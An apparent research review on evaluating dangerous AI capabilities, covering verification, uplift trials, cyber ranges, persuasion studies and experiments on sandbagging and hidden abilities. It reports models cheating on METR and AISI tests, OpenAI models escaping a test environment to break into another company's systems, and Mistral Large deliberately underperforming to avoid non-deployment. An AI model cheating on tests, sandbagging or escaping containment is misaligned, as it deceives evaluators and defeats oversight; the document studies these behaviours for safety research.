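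Wu and Hilton's method gives a probability over random inputs, and Yang and colleagues' gives one over random replies to a fixed prompt. Neither measures the risk when someone chooses the prompt deliberately. Twelve random letters have about a one in 10^17 chance of matching a given twelve-letter password, but a person who knows the password can type it every time. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, even without any intent to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

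### Proof

Formal verification aims to prove that a network's outputs have some property for every input in a set. It doesn't need to try the inputs one by one. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. It has two internal units,

h₁ = max(0, a − b) and h₂ = max(0, b − a)

and its output is h₁ + h₂. Suppose an output above 2 would be dangerous. Since a − b can't exceed 1, neither can h₁, and the same goes for h₂. The output therefore never exceeds 2. This short argument covers infinitely many inputs.

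Suppose instead that an output above 1.5 would be dangerous. The network is still safe, because h₁ and h₂ can't both be above zero, so the output never exceeds 1. But the argument above doesn't show this, because it treats the two units separately. To prove it, we have to consider two cases. If a is at least b, then h₂ is 0 and the output is at most 1. The same reasoning applies with h₁ if b is at least a. Each unit can add a choice between two cases, so a network with 300 units can have up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Verification programs save work by discarding many cases at once, but there is generally still a trade-off between loose bounds that prove too little and exact bounds that take too long to compute.

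Reluplex, a verification program from 2017, proved properties of drone collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units each. Later programs have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, typically proving that small changes to one picture can't change its classification. A proof about every prompt someone could give a language model would have to cover far more inputs and a network with billions of parameters.

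A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. "The output is at most 1.5" is exact, unlike "the reply doesn't help anyone build a weapon". Wu and Hilton suggest making such properties exact by defining them in terms of another model's answer. For example, a program counts as buggy if GPT-4's answer to whether it contains bugs ends with "yes". A proof could then apply to both models together, but it would have to cover a much larger system, and it would show only that GPT-4's answer would never end with "yes".

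### Predicting test results in advance

Nobody can predict every output, but evaluators can test how well people predict some of them. Chan proposes prediction evaluations, in which the developer sees a model's results on one set of tests and then predicts whether it will succeed or fail on another. In his example, a regulator writes the new tests, which cover the same kind of task with more varied inputs, and describes them to the developer in detail. If the predictions are poor, the regulator could demand more testing or closer monitoring, or block the model's release.

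A developer can be right more than half the time without understanding the model. Suppose a model fails 180 of 200 hard tasks. A developer who predicts failure every time is right 90% of the time but misses all 20 successes, which are the results that matter for safety. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and how much computing its training used. The control group would probably also predict failure on most hard tasks, so the developer would get no credit for doing the same.

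The 3/n limit also applies to predictions. A developer who gets all 300 predictions right can be 95% confident that their error rate is below 1% on tasks of the same kind.

Chan raises several doubts about his own proposal. A developer who is unsure how far its test results generalise could run more tests instead of making predictions. People might all be so bad at prediction that testing each developer would waste time. A developer might also cheat by secretly running the tests, so the regulator would have to limit the developer's access to the model, and perhaps its time and computing power, without making the task impossible for someone who understands the model.

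He thinks that underestimating a dangerous ability may be worse than overestimating it, but if regulators punish underestimates more heavily, developers will learn to predict that their models can do everything. He suggests also grading the reasoning behind the predictions.

Chan doesn't report any trials of his procedure, but Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of a related kind of prediction in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They used a few hundred requests to predict how a model would respond to the most effective of many thousands. For each request, they calculated the probability of a harmful answer, however small, and then looked at how the highest probability grew with the number of requests.

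Researchers found that the highest probability of a harmful answer among a set of requests often grew in a regular way as the set got larger. Suppose the highest probability is 10^−8 among 100 requests and 10^−4 among 1,000, so the exponent has halved. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in requests, the highest probability will be 10^−2 among 10,000 requests and one in ten among 100,000. A developer could therefore foresee a problem that had never appeared in its tests.

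Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested forecasts on two of the company's Claude models and their base versions, with requests for help making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. In most of these experiments, a harmful answer meant a specific sentence or keyword, which is easier to measure than useful help.

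These forecasts are much better than guessing, but they only cover more requests of the same kind. Jones and colleagues assume that requests in the test and in public use come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies. Chan suggests a harder test, in which the developer sees results for some chemical weapons and has to predict the results for others. Passing it would give a regulator better evidence, though it wouldn't settle Hubinger's doubt about whether skill at predicting cases people can test carries over to cases they can't.

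## Whether outputs can be read for danger

Someone who knew a model's output for every input would still need a way to mark each output as a success or a failure. A calculator can check answers to addition problems, but success at most dangerous tasks depends on what happens after the model produces its output, such as whether cells grow, a server accepts a command, or a reader changes her mind.

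People can read an AI model's output in full and still not know whether it will work, as a study of AI-designed viruses shows. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models to propose complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and can't infect people. The models generated thousands of candidates. The researchers filtered out the less promising ones by computer, then made and tested 285. Only 16 worked, even though the researchers knew the full sequence of every genome they tested.

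### Reading, simulating and trying

Asking an expert to read an output is the cheapest way to judge it, and also the safest, because nobody has to make or attack anything. But the expert may miss a mistake, and her judgement rests on past experiments, so it is least reliable for methods that nobody has tried.

A simulation works best when it simulates a computer. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that in mathematics and program search, checking a proposed solution costs almost nothing, while each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A simulated company network can run the same software as a real one, so a command that works in the simulation should work on an identical network. It is uncertain how closely real networks resemble the simulated one.

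Testing an output in the real world gives the strongest evidence, but nobody can do this for the worst harms. Pathogen researchers have to use a harmless stand-in and then argue that the dangerous version would behave the same way. Realistic hacking tests can also get out of control. CSIS reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that would help them cheat on the test.

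Testers can sometimes try models on a real system of their own. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faults in a staging copy of their research platform. They found a misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This is direct evidence about a real, defended system, but it comes from one platform and shows what skilled staff and models achieved together.

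### How cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score

Evaluators may not be able to determine what a model can do even with a record of everything it did in a test. In June 2026, the non-profit AI evaluator METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is how long aSkilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

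Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed what the final tests would check. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

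For example, a model might make ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours, solving three honestly, cheating on four and failing three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, so its time horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 20 hours. If the evaluator discards the four cheating attempts, the model succeeds on three of the remaining six and the horizon is exactly 20 hours.

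| How the evaluator treats cheating | Success rate in the invented example | METR's time horizon for Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 3 of 10 | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempt | 3 of 6 | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | 7 of 10 | over 270 hours | none reported |

All three figures come from the same set of attempts. The lowest puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

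METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its tasks can't reliably measure anything near 270 hours, and discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. It fell back on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. From these it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

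Predicting every output would remove some of this uncertainty. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so someone who knew every output could look for wordings that make Sol attempt the long tasks honestly. Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability supports the same approach, since a model that steals the answer is not attempting the task.

But how to count the cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know, so more outputs wouldn't settle it. An employer who needs working software should count a stolen answer as a failure. For someone worried about network attacks, a model that finds and exploits a security hole in the software around it has shown a relevant skill, perhaps more relevant than the coding task itself.

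Hacking tests have the same problem. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on AISI tests in which models had to find a hidden string, called a flag, inside a simulated system. All five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried shortcuts or forbidden actions at least some of the time. A correct flag therefore doesn't prove that the model has the skill being tested. A full transcript would show how the model found the flag, but the evaluator would still have to judge whether a similar shortcut exists in real networks.

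### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct evidence on biology is the laboratory trial that CSIS cites, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

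Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce virus particles and measure RNA. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

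The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Other measures favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and completion rates were higher in the AI group for 21 of them. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

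Because so few people finished, the trial can't rule out a meaningful benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. They had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. In a separate survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. These forecasters and experts greatly overestimated how many novices would finish, and expected a large benefit from AI that did not appear in the main result. Someone with a complete list of a model's outputs would have to make the same kind of judgement about what novices could do with them.

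A specialist could have foreseen part of the result from the outputs alone, because the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations by the research groups SecureBio and RAND, also found that incorrect advice was common, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. It reports that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the trial probably understates how much current models could help a novice.

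The outputs wouldn't have shown how participants would use the models. Two in five participants with AI access never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also fail to recognise a wrong answer or not know what to ask next. Even if the advice is now correct, it would take another trial to find out how many more novices succeed with it.

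### Uplift and knowledge quizzes

The trial was designed to measure uplift, which for a given person and task is

U = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

On the trial's main measure, the figure was 5.2% for people with the model and 6.6% for people without it, so average uplift was −1.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 6.6% doesn't depend on the model, so even perfect knowledge of the model's outputs would not be enough to work it out. The 5.2% depends on both the model and the person using it.

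The same model can therefore give very different uplift to different people, as in this invented example:

| User | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 3% | 2 points |
| Graduate student | 30% | 65% | 35 points |
| Specialist | 95% | 96% | 1 point |

Good advice can't help the novice, who lacks too much else, and the specialist hardly needs it. CSIS compares this to climbing a ladder where each person starts with some rungs already in place. The rungs include money, materials, equipment and training, and a model can add some of the missing ones. The virus designers, for instance, needed expert staff, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening to get their 16 successes.

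Uplift also depends on what people could use instead. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* quotes a February 2026 paper that defines uplift as doing better than "with internet-only resources". If an equally good free tool appears on the internet, a model's uplift falls to zero even though its outputs haven't changed.

For several years, companies relied on quizzes to judge whether a model could help with a weapon. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* says they reasoned that a model that couldn't pass a biology quiz could hardly help someone build a biological weapon. This was sensible while models did badly. But by September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at finding and fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts scored with internet access.

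A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. In December 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that AI systems were beating PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. Yet mid-2025 models had made no significant difference to whether novices completed the central tasks in the trial.

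Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason for this gap is that experts write the quiz questions using the correct technical terms, whereas a novice may not know enough to ask the question at all. The quiz material can also be too tidy. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because charts and images selected for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. Such tasks better test whether a model can interpret an experiment, but they still don't measure whether a person with the model's help can carry one out.

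### Attacks on simulated networks

A hacking agent can act without a human, so testers can observe much more of the path from output to effect. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent attacks by itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles, each of which tests one or a few skills in isolation.

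A real attack requires many such skills in sequence. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps and can't retry any of them, its chance of completing them all is 0.95^32, or about 19%. Real agents can retry, so this calculation doesn't give their success rate on a long attack. To measure it directly, AISI built The Last Ones, a range with 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10.

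The Last Ones had weak security, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI then built a harder range, called Zero Energy, with better security and no deliberate way in. It published the results in December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the two Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it.

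The agents started without login credentials and had to obtain the password hash of an administrator in the company's research network. A password hash is a scrambled password that an attacker can often use in place of the original. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the agents formed hypotheses about the network's defences, tested them and built their own tools. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

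Someone who knew all of these models' outputs in advance, but nothing about the network, could not have predicted the result. AISI's engineers had not planted a way in and didn't know which attacks would work. They had also misconfigured a router, which let the agents pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems directly. With a correctly configured router, the same commands would have failed at that point, and the agents would have had to find another way in. We can't tell from these runs whether they would have found one.

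The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because better scaffolds or larger budgets might improve them. This is reasonable as a claim about what the models can do on this range, but it doesn't give a minimum success rate against real companies, which would in some ways be harder to attack. The range had no security staff to respond to an intrusion, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI also tested the models alone, so it did not measure how much they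 would help a human attacker.

Three months earlier, the security company Irregular had reached a more reassuring verdict on one of the same models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. The difference matters because OpenAI defines its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities partly in terms of hardened targets. The two results needn't conflict, since "hardened" can describe very different systems and the test conditions may also have differed. In Irregular's tests of evading detection, GPT-6 Astra succeeded only 52% of the time. Zero Energy was a weaker test of evasion because it had automated protection on its machines but no security team watching for intruders.

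### Persuading people

The effect of a persuasive message depends on who reads it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI model or a human persuader. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

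The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on average, 4.6 points less than AI did. Many of them then returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, they still shifted opinions by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

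The AI normally replied in less than a second with messages of nearly 300 words. When the researchers made it write about 55 words and wait around 92 seconds, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. An output function specifies the words of a reply but not how quickly they arrive. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

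People can learn a good deal about how persuasive the conversations are from reading them. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of checkable factual claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Someone who had predicted all the models' outputs could therefore count the claims and estimate which model would persuade people best. But the researchers found this pattern by measuring the opinions of thousands of people, and it might not hold for other kinds of persuasion. In earlier work, conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

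The fourth experiment therefore measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI model or a professional canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Readers can't tell from a conversation's text how long its effect will last, and that greatly affects how dangerous a persuasive model would be. The participants were paid volunteers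 who had agreed to talk at length with a stranger, so the results may not apply to people who would ignore a stranger's message.

### Adding a model of the world

Someone who thinks complete prediction is enough can extend the earlier reply about servers to cells and people, since how they respond is also a fact about the world. Anyone who knew all these responses could work out the harm without testing the model. For a given user and situation, let h be a complete history of everything the model outputs and everything that happens in response. Then

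P(harm) = Σ_h M(h) W(h) H(h)

where the sum runs over all possible histories. M(h) is the product of the model's probabilities for its outputs in that history, W(h) is the product of the probabilities of all the responses, and H(h) is 1 if the history ends in harm and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose only one history leads to harm, and the model's part of it has a probability of 0.8. If the router is misconfigured and the network's part has a probability of 0.5, the risk is 0.4. If a correctly configured router blocks the attack, W(h) is 0 and so is the risk. The model's outputs supply the 0.8 in both cases.

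This reply is correct, but it implies that the outputs alone don't establish the danger. Someone still has to test what the outputs do, and for biology and persuasion that testing may be the slower and more expensive part of the work.

Someone also has to check that the model of the world is accurate. The experts who forecast the results of the laboratory trial relied on a mental model that was wrong. A much more accurate one might itself be dangerous. If a program could reliably identify which 16 of 285 virus designs would work, an evaluator could use it to assess an AI model's outputs, but an attacker could also use it to choose a design.

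For some models, predicting every output would be enough to rule out danger without further tests. If every output is gibberish, a refusal or something a novice could find in a schoolbook, then no plausible facts about computer networks or cells would make the model's help dangerous. But the models that evaluators now worry about already produce working attacks and expert-level answers, so this method is of little use for them.

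## What experiments on hidden abilities have found

A model may fail a test of dangerous capabilities because it lacks the ability, because the evaluator gave it a poor prompt or the wrong tools, because safety training taught it to refuse, or because it is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

Nobody knows how often tests understate what models can do, because finding out would require another way to measure the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that researchers knew of only a few natural examples of such understatement. In one, some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Small shortfalls are probably common, though. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that some models that nobody had taught to hide anything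 gained 10 percentage points after training on a single worked example from a test.

Refusal is the easiest cause to deal with. It usually shows in the transcript, and Greenblatt's team cites several studies in which a little fine-tuning undid a model's safety training. But removing refusals doesn't remove sandbagging. Taylor's team trained models to comply with harmful requests until they almost never refused, but the sandbagging models recovered none of their hidden ability, and most of their scores fell.

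With so few natural cases of concealment to study, researchers build models with hidden abilities and then see which methods find them.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has a capability if some prompt brings it out without supplying it. This definition is close to the orthodox analysis with a limit on inputs. They call a capability hidden if the evaluator doesn't know any prompt that brings it out.

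To create such cases, they fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters on examples that gave strong answers when the prompt contained a password. When it didn't, the examples gave answers from a much weaker model, usually one with 1 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models performed well with the password and poorly without it. The researchers then tried to restore the models' performance without using the password.

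For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 good answers did little better than four. One example is too little to teach a model to program, but it can change which of two learned ways of answering the model uses. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorise.

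Training on one category of maths problem also restored performance on the others, and training on code could restore maths. This sometimes happened even when each subject had its own password. But training on subjects the researchers had left out when locking the model wasn't very effective, and the lock tended to spread to those subjects.

Weak demonstrations were a more serious problem. When the researchers used answers from Llama-7B, which often made mistakes, the locked model became better than Llama-7B but stayed below the level it reached with the password, however many answers it was trained on. Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusion Anthropic could draw from that test.

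The researchers added the locks to models that had already learned the task, so fine-tuning might succeed only because the locks are superficial. To check this, they trained tiny models with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, but still few. A lock that forms throughout a large model's training could be harder to remove, and nobody has tested one.

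In other early work on concealment, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) showed that people can prompt or fine-tune a model to do badly on chosen tests while it keeps its general performance, according to the summary in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024). This shows that sandbagging is possible, but not that models do it without being prompted or trained to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, describes one influential study in which researchers instructed the model to answer certain questions wrongly. A model that gives wrong answers under such an instruction has shown that it can follow instructions.

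*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of recovering hidden abilities from password-locked models, including worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on the task. Methods based on fine-tuning generally worked best, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

### Learning without examples to copy

Fine-tuning on demonstrations requires someone who can produce good answers. Nobody can do this for some dangerous tasks, but an evaluator might still recognise a success. Reinforcement learning suits these tasks because the model makes many attempts itself, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

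Greenblatt's team tried several versions of this on password-locked models. In one, the model attempted 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers and repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and explaining faults in code. It did much worse in maths, because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at maths and so produced almost no right answers to reinforce.

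The arithmetic of a common method shows why. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training strengthens or weakens each attempt according to its advantage,

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

where r_i is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the average reward for that problem, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, no attempt is better than the average and training has nothing to reinforce. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will produce about 80 successes in 80,000 tries. A model that succeeds once in a billion will almost certainly produce none, and 80,000 tries will teach it nothing.

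A model that could do a task might hide the ability during reinforcement learning by never trying the actions that would earn a reward. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Jang's team trained models with 14 billion parameters to do this, then tried to restore their abilities with further reinforcement learning.

One model normally passed about 65% of the checks in a coding test, but only about 20% when the prompt contained a sign that the task came from a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning restored the ability in versions that had been trained only a little to do worse on these marked prompts. Versions with more of that training still scored low on marked prompts and normally on the others. In a test on hazardous biology, another model improved on ordinary prompts but got worse on marked ones, although the researchers rewarded right answers on both.

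Jang and colleagues also trained models to fail at a task whatever the prompt. On four-choice biology questions, one model began at 25%, the score expected from guessing, and rose above 50% with reinforcement learning. Another, trained to fail in a different way, didn't improve.

Training on demonstrations worked where training with rewards had failed. Ten steps on correct examples raised the biology model's accuracy on marked prompts from 80% to 98%. The coding model had been harder to restore, but it recovered fully after about 100 steps on answers from a model less than a third of its size. The researchers had kept only the smaller model's good answers, which may explain why those answers worked better for training than Llama-7B's had.

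These models resisted only after special training. Jang's team also examined leading models without that training and found that some reasoned explicitly about holding back exploration when they had enough information about how they were being trained. They did so more often when they found the information in their surroundings than when the researchers stated it in the instructions. Reasoning about a strategy is far from carrying it out consistently through a whole training run, and the team concluded that the models mainly lacked a tendency to act on such plans.

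### Signs that a low score is false

An evaluator might try to detect concealment without first recovering the ability. Psychologists test for faked memory loss with multiple-choice questions. Someone who knows none of the answers will score close to chance, so a much lower score suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. On 100 four-choice questions, guessing gives about 25 right answers and is very unlikely to give 10 or fewer.

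*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested small language models that had been told to underperform. They tended to favour answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the correct ones, so their scores didn't reveal that they were underperforming deliberately. A model that scores at chance may therefore still know the correct answers.

Tice's team damaged models on purpose instead. They added random noise to the weights, at about 100 strengths and with five different sets of random numbers, and compared the best score from any noisy version with the original:

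φ = (best score with noise) / (score without noise)

Noise should make an honest model worse, but in a sandbagging model it may break whatever causes the underperformance before it destroys the ability. For models instructed to answer wrongly, φ rose significantly on all 17 combinations of model and test that the team analysed in this way. A password-locked maths model reached a φ of 5, compared with 1 when its prompt contained the password.

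Such ratios are easy to misread because they depend on the starting score. A rise from 5% to 50% gives a φ of 10, while a rise from 50% to 95% gives only 1.9. Choosing the best of about 500 noisy versions also makes some improvement likely by luck. One model had a φ of 1.14 when answering a maths test honestly and only 1.18 when sandbagging on questions about hazardous knowledge. A classifier based on φ still identified sandbagging correctly 96% of the time on models it hadn't seen.

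In one case, a model underperformed without being told to. Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion parameters, was instructed to do its best on school maths problems, but a note among its files warned that developers would not deploy it if it did too well. It got about 67% right and wrote in its reasoning that it was giving wrong answers to stay below the limit. Two noisy versions of the model got all 30 problems right and did not mention the note. This is closer to natural sandbagging than a password-locked model is, although the researchers wrote the note and made sure the model read it.

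Later tests were less encouraging. Taylor's team added noise to models they had trained to imitate a weaker model. φ averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they weren't, a statistically significant difference but too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger. Jang's team got better results with their coding model, whose performance on marked prompts rose for a while as they added noise. They also found that another AI model could tell their locked models from honest, weaker ones by reading only the final answers. Both methods may have worked because the locked models had learned to reason openly about underperforming.

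### The auditing games

Most of these experiments tested methods on models that the researchers knew to be sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran a more realistic experiment in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging, and on which tests.

Two of the models were sandbaggers based on Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many kinds of task unless its prompt contained a password. Oak did so only on hacking puzzles, and a small detail of the prompt's format served as its password. The other three models did not sandbag, but two had odd habits meant to mislead the blue team, such as overusing double negatives. The third, Yew, was a small model with extra layers that did nothing.

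The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine internal activity, without training the models. It got one model out of five right. It accused all three honest models and reported that Cedar was the only one safe to deploy. It even accused Yew, although it had a copy of the same small model as a trusted reference. Yew seemed to have far more parameters, and the team took its ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones. (The rules rewarded confident verdicts, so the team probably exaggerated its certainty.)

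Prompting misled the team because it also improved honest models' performance. Some improved more than Cedar did, even with prompts that had no obvious connection to the task, such as Bible verses. Probes for deception did better and gave high readings for Cedar on many tests. But they also reacted to one honest model's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

In a second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. Fine-tuning Cedar on one correct answer raised its scores so sharply that the team identified it as hiding its abilities. Training also helped the team clear one honest model. But training led the team to wrongly clear Oak, which the team had correctly accused in the first phase. The team had trained Oak on examples from other tests, seen no improvement on the hacking puzzles, and run out of time before trying an example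 from those puzzles.

After the game, Taylor's team also tried showing models a worked example. One solved hacking puzzle raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, while Oak's password raised it by only 13. Most of the gain from the example therefore can't be ability that the lock was hiding. Oak may have learned something new from the example, or it may have had an ability that it had failed to show for ordinary reasons. Honest models also improved. One gained 10 points on a difficult science test, and most became almost perfect at noughts and crosses, where the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

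Fine-tuning on one worked example from the test fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models, yet the blue team correctly classified only two of five models in the second phase. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* concludes that removing sandbagging can be easier than detecting it. An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can fine-tune it without deciding whether it was hiding anything. Detection still matters because a model that sandbags of its own accord may deceive people in other ways. Detection methods that use only inputs and outputs did worst, and these are often the only methods available to outside evaluators.

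The games involved only one blue team and a few models, so we can't infer from them how often these methods would succeed in general. The sandbagging models may also have been unusual. They had learned directly when to fail and didn't need to reason about it, which made them hard to detect by reading their reasoning but perhaps made their abilities easy to restore with fine-tuning.

### Models that recognise a test

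A model that sandbags without special training would probably need to notice that it was being tested, which leading models can often do. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this ability, built from transcripts of both safety tests and ordinary use. Evaluators can also use it to find out which of their own tests are easiest to spot. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found signs of the ability in the internal activity of all six open models they studied. In the models whose training history they could follow, the ability was present before any training to follow instructions.

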